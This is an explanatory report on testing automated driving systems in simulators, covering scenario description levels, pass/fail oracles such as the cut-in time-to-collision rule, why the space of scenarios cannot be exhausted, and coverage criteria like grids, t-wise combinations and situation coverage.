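# The unbounded scenario space of driving simulators and the limits it sets on confidence in autonomous vehicles

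## How a driving system is tested in a simulator

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Developers test these systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulators, programs that compute how a vehicle and the traffic around it move over time. A simulated run costs little, hurts nobody, and can start from a situation that a test driver might wait years to meet. A simulator can also generate far more situations than anyone could run, so every set of simulated tests covers only a sample of them.

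Regulators now have an interest in how developers choose which scenarios to simulate. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, including a shared method for validating vehicles. The European Union already had its own type-approval rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which let manufacturers use simulation to verify their safety concept but not to replace a set of required physical tests.

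An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to drive, including types of road, weather, speeds, times of day and kinds of traffic. A motorway system might have an ODD of dry or wet motorways, without snow, at up to 130 km/h. An amendment to UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets the same top speed, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists the amendment as adopted.

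### One run, from start to verdict

A simulator can test a cut-in on a motorway, for example. The vehicle under test, which engineers call the ego vehicle, drives at 110 km/h. A car in the next lane drives at 80 km/h and starts to move into the ego vehicle's lane when the ego vehicle is 30 metres behind. The car moves sideways at 1 metre per second. A tester writes these values into a file together with the road, the weather and the vehicle models. The simulator loads the file and puts both cars in their starting positions.

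From there the run advances in small steps of, say, a tenth of a second. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe each step with two functions. If *q*ᵢ is the state of the ego vehicle at step *i* and *s*ᵢ is the state of everything that moves around it, then

*q*ᵢ₊₁ = π_e(*q*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) and *s*ᵢ₊₁ = π_o(*q*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ).

The first function contains the ADS, and the second moves the other road users. Both take the whole current state as input. This makes the simulation a closed loop, in which what the ADS does at one step can change what the other road users do at the next, and vice versa.

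In the example, the ego vehicle gains on the other car at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. The other car takes a little over a second to move 30 centimetres into the ego vehicle's lane. If the ADS has not braked by then, the gap has shrunk to about 20 metres. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives a time to collision of 2.4 seconds, which is how long the cars have if neither changes speed. If the ADS now brakes at 3 m/s², it takes 2.8 seconds to slow to the other car's speed of 80 km/h, and the gap shrinks by another 11.6 metres in that time. The run stops with the cars about 8 metres apart.

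An automatic check, which testers call an oracle, then goes through the recorded states and returns pass or fail for each property of interest. For cut-ins the European Commission's regulation contains a rule that a program can apply directly. The vehicle has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other car is more than 30 centimetres into the lane, is above a threshold. The regulation's published thresholds fit the formula

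threshold = *v* / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where *v* is the closing speed, β the strongest braking assumed (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ the 0.1 seconds allowed for starting to brake and τ the 0.3 seconds allowed for reaching full braking. For a closing speed of 30 km/h this gives 0.94 seconds, or a gap of just under 8 metres. A collision after a cut-in at 20 metres is therefore a plain fail. After a cut-in at 6 metres it is not, because braking could not have prevented it. The rule also exempts cases in which the other car was visible for less than 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

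The same run can pass one check and fail another. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) compares three checks: no collision, a time to collision that stays above 1 second, and a limit on how close the required braking comes to the maximum available. If an ADS let the gap in the example shrink to 8 metres and then braked instantly at 6 m/s², it would stop closing in with about 2 metres left. It would pass the first check but fail the second, because its time to collision had dropped to 0.96 seconds.

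A collision in the simulator is also not always the fault of the ADS. Who is at fault depends largely on how the tester controls the other cars. The simplest way is to script them to follow fixed paths whatever the ego vehicle does. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of one method that gave the other cars random starting positions and constant speeds. The other cars caused all 1,109 accidents that the method produced. Letting the other cars react to the ego vehicle is not enough to prevent this. AV-Fuzzer, a tool that does so, generated 192 accidents, and a manual review attributed 151 of them to the other cars.

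### Scenes, scenarios and levels of description

A scene describes the road, its surroundings, and the position and speed of everyone on the road at one instant. A scenario is a series of scenes over time. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) calls a scenario with pass/fail criteria a test case.

People describe scenarios at several levels of detail, for a practical reason. The experts who look for hazards early in a project work in ordinary language, and a simulator needs numbers. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels to connect the two: functional, logical and concrete. Later work put a fourth, the abstract scenario, between the first two. The cut-in looks like this at each of them (the ranges are only illustrative):

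| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | "On a motorway, a slower car moves into the gap ahead of the ego vehicle." |
| Abstract | Formal conditions: car B is in a lane next to the ego vehicle's; later B is ahead of it in the same lane; B is slower throughout. |
| Logical | Ego speed 60 to 130 km/h; B's speed 60 to 130 km/h; B's sideways speed 0.5 to 2 m/s; gap at the start of the lane change 5 to 60 m. |
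| Concrete | Ego speed 110 km/h; B's speed 80 km/h; sideways speed 1 m/s; gap 30 m. |

A simulator can run only the concrete scenario. The abstract scenario is the least intuitive of the four. It specifies, in machine-readable form, which conditions must hold but not how the traffic reaches them, so the same few conditions cover a cut-in on a bend or one with five other cars nearby. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents a cut-in as a single change in a graph of the vehicles' relative positions, in which a vehicle's relation to the ego vehicle switches from "neighbour" to "leading".

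Describing a real cut-in with a few parameters loses information. In the UN lane-keeping regulation, the car that cuts in holds a constant speed and moves sideways at a constant rate until it has crossed a lane 3.5 metres wide. Real drivers brake or speed up halfway through. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated cut-ins recorded on German motorways twice each, once with the recorded motion and once in parameterised form. The choice of parameters significantly affected the verdicts. Even testing every value in a logical scenario covers only the cut-ins that its parameters can express.

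The term "concrete scenario" is also ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings: what the tester specifies before the run, and the full record afterwards of where each road user was at every moment. The specification fixes the starting scene but not which models will drive the vehicles, so two versions of the ADS that start from the same file may brake at different moments and produce different records. Below, "concrete scenario" means the specification, which sets one value for every parameter and defines a single test case.

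### What the ADS receives as input

"Tested in simulation" covers setups that exercise quite different parts of the system.

The cheapest method is to replay a log. The developer feeds the ADS sensor data from a real drive and compares its planned path with the one the human driver took. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this open-loop evaluation. Replay tests perception on real images and whether the plan is sensible at that instant. But the plan doesn't affect what the ADS sees next. If the ADS would have braked a second later than the human did, the next recorded frame still shows the gap that the human left. Some well-known benchmarks that are called simulations are close to log replay. In the first version of NAVSIM, the system plans once, the simulator plays the plan out for a few seconds, and nothing in the scene reacts. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous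 Driving* (2026) classes it as open-loop for that reason.

In an intermediate form of testing, used for instance in *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego vehicle moves freely and receives simulated sensor data while every other car repeats its recorded path. The traffic is realistic until the ego vehicle does something the original driver did not. If it brakes harder for the cut-in, the car behind cannot respond and drives into it. *AETHER* (2026) reports that evaluation by log replay systematically attributes such collisions to the driving software.

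Object-level simulation is closed-loop but leaves out the sensors. The simulator gives the planning software a list of objects with their exact positions and speeds, and simple driver models move the other cars. The nuPlan simulator works this way. *Dash2Sim* (2026) explains that nuPlan needs a simulator interface, a map for route planning and a model of how other drivers react, in addition to the recorded drive. Object-level simulation tests only decisions, so in the cut-in it can show whether the ADS brakes early enough once it has the other car's position, but not whether the cameras would have detected the car in low sun.

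To test the whole chain from sensor input to steering, the simulator has to produce raw sensor data at every step, meaning camera images and often laser scanner returns. Older tools draw the images with a game engine, while newer ones reconstruct them from recorded drives or generate them with a neural network. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a generative model produces new sensor data after each action by the driving software. The test results also depend on the quality of the images. *RECAST* (2026) kept the driving software fixed and changed only how the simulator drew the other cars, and the outcomes differed. A failure at this level may therefore come from a fault in the ADS or a flaw in the rendering, and the test result alone is not enough to tell which.

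### Testing by distance and testing by scenario

The traditional way to show that a car is safe is to drive it a long way and count what goes wrong. For rare events such as fatal crashes, this takes billions of miles, which is the main reason the industry turned to scenario-based testing. Testers pick the situations that matter, vary them deliberately, and skip the hours of empty road.

Testing by distance and testing by scenario are more alike than they seem. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) points out that a long drive is itself a series of concrete scenarios, determined by traffic. The operational distribution is how often each scenario occurs in real driving within the ODD. Testing by distance samples from this distribution automatically, whereas people who test by scenario choose their own distribution, usually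 one weighted heavily towards dangerous situations.

The German recordings give an idea of the operational distribution of cut-ins. Drones filmed more than 100,000 vehicles at six motorway sites, and de Gelder and Op den Camp found 2,992 cut-ins in the footage. Only 362 of them involved a car that was clearly slower than the one behind and less than two seconds ahead of it. The recordings contained no collisions or near-collisions. To get failures, the two researchers had to rerun each cut-in with a shorter gap, down to a fifth of a second of driving time.

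Whether this is appropriate depends on what the test is for. A developer looking for faults wants the short gaps, because a failed run shows where to repair the software. The number of failures matters little in itself, and 40 crashes in 1,000 hard cut-ins would not mean that 4% of cut-ins on the road will end in a crash. Someone deciding whether to release the vehicle needs to estimate how often it will fail in use, so the scenarios have to follow the operational distribution, or the analyst has to correct for the difference.

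Software engineers have for decades drawn this distinction between debug testing and acceptance testing. Finding many faults may also improve safety less than expected. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many such faults barely changes the system's reliability. They also warn against treating the match between method and purpose as a strict rule, because random driving also finds faults, and hand-picked scenarios can support an estimate of risk if the analyst knows how common each one is.

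### Two meanings of "nominal"

Testers often separate nominal scenarios from the rest, but the literature uses "nominal" in two ways. The European Commission defines nominal traffic scenarios as reasonably foreseeable situations inside the ODD in which interactions with other road users are non-critical. It puts critical scenarios and failures of the vehicle's own components in separate categories. Li and colleagues use the word more broadly, for all conditions the vehicle is designed to handle, meaning that it is within its ODD, nothing on it is broken, and other road users obey the rules. These conditions include the hardest situations the vehicle can still get through safely, which Li and colleagues most want to test.

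Suppose the car in the example cuts in only 9 metres ahead. The ego vehicle can avoid a crash only by braking almost immediately and almost as hard as it can. This cut-in is critical in the Commission's sense, but it is nominal in the wider sense if the other driver broke no rule. At 6 metres, no amount of braking can prevent a crash, and Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when a test fails the ADS for that crash.

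From here on, this report uses "nominal" in the first, narrower sense of an ordinary scenario inside the ODD, with typical values and road users who follow the rules. A corner case is a rare or extreme scenario near the limit of what the vehicle can handle, such as the cut-in at 9 metres. It is often a rare combination of individually ordinary values.

A developer might take the logical cut-in scenario from the table, run 10,000 concrete versions of it, some nominal and some close to the limit, and find that the ADS passes every time. Speeds and gaps vary continuously, so infinitely many versions are possible, and the developer has tested 10,000 of them in one simulator with one version of the software. What can anyone justifiably conclude from these passes about the untested cut-ins, and about the vehicle on the road?

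## Why the possible scenarios cannot all be run

"Infinitely many scenarios" can mean three things. First, speeds and gaps are continuous, so each has infinitely many possible values. Second, if a tester keeps only a few values of each, the number of combinations is finite but soon exceeds any test budget, meaning the number of runs that time, computing power and money allow for one version of the software. Third, traffic keeps producing situations that none of the tester's parameters describe.

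The continuity of quantities such as speed and distance causes the least trouble on its own. A computer can store only a finite number of values, although a simulator that uses 64-bit floating-point numbers can still represent about 5 × 10¹⁵ different speeds between 60 and 130 km/h. Most of those differences don't matter. Similarly, if a vehicle passes a test with a gap of 30 metres, few engineers would worry about a gap of 30.001 metres. So testers choose a step size, run one scenario per step and assume that the result holds in between.

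### The size of a finite grid

If a logical scenario has *n* parameters, and the tester allows *v*₁ values for the first, *v*₂ for the second and so on, the number of concrete scenarios is

*N* = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ.

For the cut-in scenario in the table above, steps of 1 km/h give 71 values for each car's speed, steps of 0.1 m/s give 16 sideways speeds, and steps of 1 metre give 56 gaps. That makes 4.5 million combinations, about half of which are ruled out because the other car has to be slower than the ego vehicle. A developer could run the remaining 2.2 million. But this grid keeps six other variables constant: the bend of the road, the lane width, the grip of the tyres, the rain, the height of the sun and the type of the other car. With ten values for each, the total is 2.2 trillion, which would take six years to test at a billion runs a day.

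In a 2019 estimate, the formula gave about 10³¹ test cases for an example set of nine motorway scenarios, including cut-ins, lane changes and the approach to the end of a traffic jam. At a billion runs a day, testing them all would take 10²² days, roughly two billion times the age of the universe. The parameters and step sizes were expert guesses, because nobody had data to set them. But even if the guesses made the total a million times too large, testing would still take 10¹⁶ days.

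### Choosing the step size

A coarse grid leaves gaps in which the ADS can fail unnoticed, but a fine one takes too many runs. Halving the step for each of n parameters multiplies the number of runs by about 2ⁿ, which is 16 for the four-parameter cut-in and about 1,000 for a scenario with ten parameters. The tester also cannot know beforehand which step is fine enough, because that depends on the size of the failure regions the tests are meant to find. A failure region is a set of scenarios in which the ADS fails for the same underlying reason.

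Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how accurately a coarse grid separates passes from failures. An earlier method had used a 33 × 33 grid, or 1,089 cells, for scenarios with two parameters. The same resolution with five parameters takes 39 million cells. Tu and colleagues had a budget of 1,000 runs for each of ten five-parameter scenarios, so their grid had only four values per parameter, and each run represented a cell spanning a quarter of each parameter's range. A run failed if the vehicle came within a metre of another road user. The researchers determined the true pass and fail regions by interpolating results from a finer grid. The coarse grid correctly identified only 25% of the region where the planning software failed, and 19% of the region it marked as a pass was actually a fail. Grids had done well with one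 or two parameters but got worse as the number rose to five.

Aviation has the same problem, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers of machine-learning systems to show complete coverage of the operational design domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues tried this in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) for software that advises pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft. They described an encounter with five variables, which gave a grid of 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9, or 55,296,000, cells. They cut this to 192,000 by holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and ignoring the previous advice to the pilot, then used physics to remove the cells in which the aircraft were moving apart or could not meet in the time left, which left 76,416.

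Physical constraints removed 60% of the cells, but adding one parameter with three values would more than offset this. Most of the overall reduction came from dropping two variables, which depends on a judgement that they can be left out. Stefani and colleagues also had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but those simulations were not designed for coverage, and the rows fell into only 3.4% of the 192,000 cells.

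### How interaction adds dimensions

Four numbers describe the start of the cut-in, but the run lasts several seconds, during which everyone on the road can react. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) uses three-second segments from highD, the drone recordings of German motorways described earlier. Each segment contains up to nine vehicles, each described by two position coordinates and two velocities at 75 time steps. Describing three seconds of traffic therefore takes up to 9 × 4 × 75 = 2,700 numbers.

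Most of these numbers can't vary freely. A car's later positions follow from its starting position and its velocities, which cuts the count to about 1,370. Velocities can't change instantly, and drivers mostly stay in their lanes and keep their distance. If each driver chose one pedal position and one steering angle per second, four starting values and six choices would describe each vehicle. That makes ten numbers per vehicle, or 90 for all nine. Roßberg and colleagues trained a neural network that compresses a segment to 64 numbers. But they chose 64 themselves, so it doesn't measure how many independent dimensions motorway traffic has, and the network reproduces the traffic only approximately.

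Even if each of the 64 numbers could take only two values, there would be 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take 50 million years to run at a billion a day. Longer scenarios need more numbers. With one choice of pedal and steering per second, a minute of the same traffic requires 1,116 numbers to describe.

Using driver models in a simulator leaves fewer dimensions to test, because the tester sets only the starting positions and a few settings for each model. But the runs then contain only behaviour that the models can produce.

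### How far away the nearest test is

A tester might settle for less than running every scenario and require only that each possible scenario lies close to one that has been run. Suppose every parameter is rescaled so that its range goes from 0 to 1, and that some run must come within a distance ε of every scenario in each parameter. One run then accounts for a cube with sides of 2ε, whose volume is (2ε)ⁿ. The whole space has a volume of 1, so the number of runs must be at least

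*N* = (1 / 2ε)ⁿ.

No placement can do better than this, because the cubes have to fill the space. A regular grid achieves this bound whenever 1/2ε is a whole number. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give the same growth for the related task of approximating a function of *n* variables when only a limit on its rate of change is known.

With ε at 5% of each range, the formula gives 10ⁿ:

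| Independent parameters | Runs needed | Time at a billion runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁴ | about a second |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10 days |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 270 million years |
| 64 | 10⁶⁴ | 10⁵⁵ days |

The developer's 10,000 cut-ins therefore cover the ranges fairly well if only the four parameters in the table of scenario levels matter. Placed on a regular grid, they come within 3.5 km/h of every speed, 2.75 metres of every gap and 0.075 m/s of every sideways speed in the ranges.

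With 20 parameters, the same 10,000 runs guarantee no better worst-case distance than a single run in the middle of every range. Donzé and Maler, in *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, give the smallest worst-case distance that *N* points can achieve with *n* parameters as 1 / (2⌊*N*^(1/*n*)⌋), where the brackets mean rounding down. For 20 parameters, this is one half whether there is one run, 10,000 or a million. Reducing it to a quarter takes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, runs.

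### When finitely many runs are enough

Engineers verify systems with infinitely many starting states by running finitely many simulations, so an infinite number of scenarios does not by itself rule out verification. In the earlier example, the cut-in at 30 metres ended with the cars about 8 metres apart. Suppose an engineer could prove that changing the starting gap by a metre changes the final gap by at most a metre. That single run would then rule out a collision for every starting gap between about 22 and 38 metres, with everything else unchanged.

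Donzé and Maler turned this idea into an algorithm. It simulates the system from one starting state, calculates how far runs from neighbouring states can drift from that run, and draws a tube around it wide enough to contain them. If the tubes cover every starting state and none touches a forbidden state, the system is safe. Otherwise the algorithm adds more starting states and repeats the process. Donzé and Maler proved that finitely many runs are enough to establish safety if the system always keeps some distance, however small, from the forbidden states. They tested the algorithm on a system with 50 variables, two of which had uncertain starting values, and one run was enough to prove it safe. When they moved the forbidden region slightly closer, the algorithm was inconclusive after 25 runs, and at a finer precision it found a failure after 63.

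In *DRYVR*, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) applied a similar method to emergency braking, lane merging and overtaking. They treated the vehicle's motion as a black box and used simulations to learn how quickly runs with similar starting conditions diverge. Typically, 15 to 20 runs were enough to find a bound on this divergence that held for nearly all other runs. Their tool then verified each benchmark, or found a counterexample, within minutes. However, the tool had the rules for switching between manoeuvres in readable form, and a large neural network that drives from camera images does not provide these.

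A formula shows what has to go right for a full ADS. Let the safety measure be the smallest distance to another car. Suppose that it changes by at most *S* metres when any or all of the parameters move across their full ranges, and by proportionally less for smaller moves. If the ADS passes every run with at least *m* metres to spare, a grid settles every scenario in between once it has about

*N* = (*S* / 2*m*)ⁿ

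runs. With *S* at 20 metres and *m* at 1 metre, this is again 10ⁿ.

The number of samples needed to approximate a function can grow exponentially with its number of parameters, even when the function is very smooth. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) reviews a proof about infinitely smooth functions with every derivative limited to at most 1. Approximating such a function everywhere can take at least 2^(*n*/2) samples when the number of parameters, *n*, is even, or about 4.3 billion samples for 64 parameters. With fewer samples, some function in the class is zero at every sampled point but reaches 1 somewhere else.

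Krieg and Ullrich also describe functions with hidden structure, for which the number of samples needed can grow far more slowly. These functions are sums of parts that each depend on only a few variables. Driving has some of this structure, since the position of the sun affects what the cameras detect but not how well the brakes work. According to the 2019 motorway estimate, testing perception, planning and the other functions separately would shrink the set of tests by a factor of 20 to 130, if the tester required coverage only of combinations of a few parameters at a time (t-wise coverage). But the parts also interact. For example, a half-second delay in detection caused by glare is harmless at a gap of 60 metres but may cause a crash at 9 metres.

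The sensitivity *S* may not be finite. An ADS makes discrete choices, such as braking or changing lanes, and a tiny change in the input can flip one. Experiments are needed to find out how regularly real driving systems behave. Even for smooth systems, the provable bounds can be loose. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015) notes that the simplest bound on how far neighbouring runs drift apart grows exponentially with time, even for some stable systems. If the bound grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every second, it allows a small initial difference to become 20 times larger in 3 seconds and 22,000 times larger in 10. The starting points then have to be closer together by the same factor in every dimension.

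The margin *m* shrinks to zero at the boundary between passing and failing. The cut-in has such a boundary because its range of gaps runs from easy cases to some at which no vehicle could avoid a crash. No finite grid can determine the outcome of every scenario near that boundary, which is where the corner cases are and where testers most need a margin.

Failures can also be rare. A failure region that spans a tenth of the range of each of four parameters fills one ten-thousandth of the space. With ten parameters it fills one ten-billionth, even though none of the values is unusual. In the later, published version of their paper, Liu and Feng argue that the problems of rare failures and many variables make each other worse. Analysts usually handle rare events with importance sampling, in which they run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correct the result. The variance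 of the corrected result can grow exponentially with the number of variables. As of 2024, many such methods could handle only short scenarios with few moving road users.

Estimating an average is much easier than checking every scenario. Krieg and Ullrich show that the typical error of an average over *N* random samples shrinks as 1/√*N*, regardless of the number of dimensions. A developer can therefore estimate how often an ADS fails in the simulator without finding every failure, although estimating the rate of rare failures still takes many runs.

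### Situations that no parameter describes

The discussion so far takes the list of parameters as given. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* that no such list can be complete. Public roads have infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so nobody can write them all down, and new ones appear after the vehicle's release. A scenario file written before electric scooters became common would probably have left them out.

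The list also depends on the vehicle. Poddey and colleagues note that metal structures can matter to a car with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant unless it can disturb one of the car's sensors. Cameras make the list especially hard to write. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives the example of a road junction. A description can include the lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users, but it can't specify the contents of every image a camera might record there.

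A test campaign can fill every cell of its coverage grid and still have no parameter for the thing that causes a crash. Roßberg and colleagues make the same criticism of scenario databases that measure coverage with predefined tags. They instead assume that an unknown category of traffic exists and calculate how much data would probably have included it. To be 95% confident of having seen a category that makes up one segment in 100,000, they need about 300,000 segments, but their own selection had about 14,000. The calculation limits how common an unseen category can be but doesn't show what the category contains.

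Companies respond by continually adding to their collections. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, practitioners described extending their scenarios with road data and generated cases. None reported an established method for deciding when the collection covers enough.

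## Choosing scenarios to cover ordinary driving

Developers cannot run every scenario, so testers divide ordinary driving into a finite number of cells, try to run at least one scenario in each, and report the percentage of cells they filled. The rule that defines the cells is called a coverage criterion. It gives testers a definite point at which to stop, but a person has to decide where each cell begins and ends, and the percentage depends heavily on that decision.

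### From the ODD to a percentage

Choosing scenarios starts with a list of the ODD's attributes. For the motorway system, these include the number of lanes, bends and ramps, road works, the road surface, rain, light and the kinds of vehicle in traffic. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) suggest in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* that such a list can be drawn from the international standard ISO 34503, which sets out how to describe an ODD, and the matching labels in ISO 34504.

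The tester then needs logical scenarios. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to get them. One is for experts to list the types of situation they find in traffic rules, specifications and safety analyses. The 2019 motorway estimate of 10³¹ test cases, given above, used such a list. Eight of its nine scenarios were common motorway situations from PEGASUS, a German research project. The ninth reconstructed a situation in which a Tesla had crashed in Switzerland in 2016.

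Alternatively, an algorithm can group similar stretches of recorded driving. Hauer and colleagues warn that the groups may not match any type of situation a person would recognise. The recordings also have to be as varied as the ODD, so repeated drives along the same 10 kilometres of straight motorway are not enough.

A recorded drive used directly as a test, without a logical scenario, may not suit the next version of the ADS. Suppose one version changes lane into a gap between two cars and gets too close to one of them. The recording is a good test for that version, but if the next version keeps a larger distance and stays in its lane, the test no longer includes a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that reusing recorded drives is generally equivalent to testing at random, and that each new system needs newly derived test cases.

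Each parameter then needs a range and bins. A range can come from a rule, such as the 130 km/h limit, or from the smallest and largest values in recordings. Each bin assumes that either every situation in it will trigger the same faulty behaviour or none will. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) calls this a uniformity hypothesis. In the cut-in example, a bin for gaps of 5 to 20 metres would break this hypothesis, because at a closing speed of 30 km/h no vehicle can avoid a crash from 5 metres, but an ADS can brake comfortably from 20 metres.

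The tester then picks at least one concrete scenario from each bin, for instance by taking the middle value or a random one. Dividing the space into bins may help less than it seems to, because, as Hauer and colleagues point out, nobody can show that testing bin by bin is generally better than drawing scenarios at random from the whole space without a theory of where the failures are.

The last step is to divide the number of filled cells by the total number of cells. De Gelder and colleagues adopt two conditions from earlier work on robots. A coverage measure has to give a percentage, and 100% has to be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven fail the first condition because they have no upper limit, and the number of faults found fails it because nobody knows how many faults there are in total.

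### Covering combinations

The simplest criterion requires each value of each parameter to appear in at least one test. It can miss failures that occur only when two particular values are combined. Testing every combination of all the parameters would avoid this, but there are too many to run. *t*-wise coverage is a compromise that requires every combination of values of any *t* parameters to appear in at least one test.

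Take four parameters of the cut-in with three values each, which gives 81 combinations. These nine runs achieve 2-wise, or pairwise, coverage:

| Run | Light | Road | Gap | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | short | car |
| 2 | day | damp | medium | lorry |
| 3 | day | wet | long | motorcycle |
| 4 | low sun | dry | medium | motorcycle |
| 5 | low sun | damp | long | car |
| 6 | low sun | wet | short | lorry |
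| 7 | night | dry | long | lorry |
| 8 | night | damp | short | motorcycle |
| 9 | night | wet | medium | car |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of values. If the ADS always fails on wet roads at night, it will fail in run 9. If it fails only on wet roads at night with a short gap, it will pass all nine runs, even though the table contains every pair of these three conditions. The nine runs cover 100% of pairs, 33% of triples (36 of 108) and 11% of full combinations (9 of 81).

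The minimum size of a suite follows from the *t* parameters with the most values. If these have *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₜ values, then

*N* ≥ *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₜ,

because those parameters alone have that many combinations and one run can contain only one of them. For the table this gives 3 × 3 = 9, and nine runs are enough. Often the minimum is out of reach. With a fifth three-valued parameter the formula still gives nine, but the smallest suite that works has eleven runs.

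The other parameters don't enter the formula, so t-wise coverage needs far fewer scenarios than the full grid. The cut-in grid from the previous section had 2.2 trillion combinations of its ten parameters. The minimum for 3-wise coverage is only about 140,000 scenarios, determined by the two speeds and the gap.

The 2019 motorway estimate applied this formula to its nine scenarios, first for the whole driving system and then for its functional layers separately. The times assume a billion runs a day, as before:

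| Criterion | Whole system | Layers tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| 3-wise | 6.8 million runs (10 minutes) | 50,000 runs (4 seconds) |
| 10-wise | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ runs (1,800 years) | 3.1 × 10¹³ runs (85 years) |

All four numbers are minimum sizes, so real suites would be larger. They also inherit the guessed step sizes behind the 10³¹ count.

### How many factors have to interact

The choice of *t* matters far more than anything else in this calculation, and 3 and 10 were assumptions. A result from ordinary software falls between the two. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failure reports from several domains and found that no failure required a combination of more than six conditions. If that held for every fault in a system, a 6-wise suite would be as good as an exhaustive one. NIST, the US standards agency, has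 a tool called ACTS that generates suites from 2-wise to 6-wise.

But Kuhn and colleagues attach conditions to this equivalence. The variables must have a small set of discrete values, and the software's behaviour must not depend on complex sequences of events. Driving meets neither condition. Speeds and gaps are continuous, so a test suite covers combinations of ranges rather than of exact values, and in a closed loop each reaction of the ADS changes the situation it faces next. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) had already noted that nobody can know in advance how many variables must interact to trigger a system's faults, and proposed collecting long-term failure data for each type of application. No such data existed for automated driving when the motorway estimate adopted the limit of six, so that limit was not based on evidence about driving.

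According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, developers usually argue that their scenarios cover each factor separately, or combinations of two or three factors at most. Such a test suite could miss a failure that occurs only when four ordinary conditions combine, such as night, a wet road, a short gap and a motorcycle.

### Testing the layers separately

The smaller numbers in the table come from functional decomposition. The tester splits the driving function into layers that detect objects, classify them, predict their movement, plan a manoeuvre and carry it out. The tester then checks each layer against its own pass criteria.

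Part of the saving comes from leaving out irrelevant parameters. The sun's direction and height can take many values but affect only perception. Leaving them out of the planning tests roughly halves the suite when *t* is high, but splitting the tests into perception and planning makes the total larger when *t* is low. The tester can also run one set of perception tests for all similar scenarios, such as those on a two-lane motorway, which saves more than half of the runs when *t* is low but adds runs when *t* is 9 or more.

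The largest contribution to the reduction by factors of 20 to 130 comes from assuming that a layer's failures should need fewer interacting factors than the whole system's, because a layer is simpler. Lowering *t* by one cuts the suite by about a factor of ten, so much of the reduction would disappear without this assumption. The assumption is plausible, but the estimate was not based on any failure data for the layers either.

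Decomposition also shifts the difficulty to setting the pass criteria. "No avoidable collision" is easy to check for a whole vehicle. For the detection layer, someone has to translate it into a requirement such as "report a car entering the lane within 0.2 seconds". That limit has to be strict enough for the shortest gap the planner will face. If it is too loose, the detection layer and the planner can both pass their tests and the vehicle can still crash. Nobody had shown at the time that separate tests could fully replace tests of the complete system.

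### Situations, tags and trees

Other criteria start from what happens in a scenario, and they differ in what they count as a cell.

Situation coverage counts combinations of starting conditions. Hawkins and Alexander tested whether covering more combinations finds more faults. In their experiment, a simple simulated car had to find a target on a small road network. Each combination was defined by three distances: from the car to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the junction before it. Each distance had six levels, which gave 216 combinations. The researchers planted faults in the car's software, such as a halved range for detecting road markings, and used the seven that were easiest to trigger.

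One test generator created random maps and discarded any that fell into a cell that already contained one. The other ran every map it created. In the same computing time, the first filled about 170 cells and the second about 78. Both found all seven faults, but an average map from the first revealed 5.05 of them and one from the second 4.50. Across test sets with different levels of coverage, coverage explained only 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

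This is weak evidence against coverage in general, because the planted faults were easy to find and the software was immature. About a third of the runs ended in an accident even with no fault planted. But the experiment shows how a tester can double the coverage and gain little. The three distances were convenient to measure, but only some of the faults were closely related to them. The guided maps did best on two faults that appeared only during overtaking, probably because longer routes gave the car more chances to overtake.

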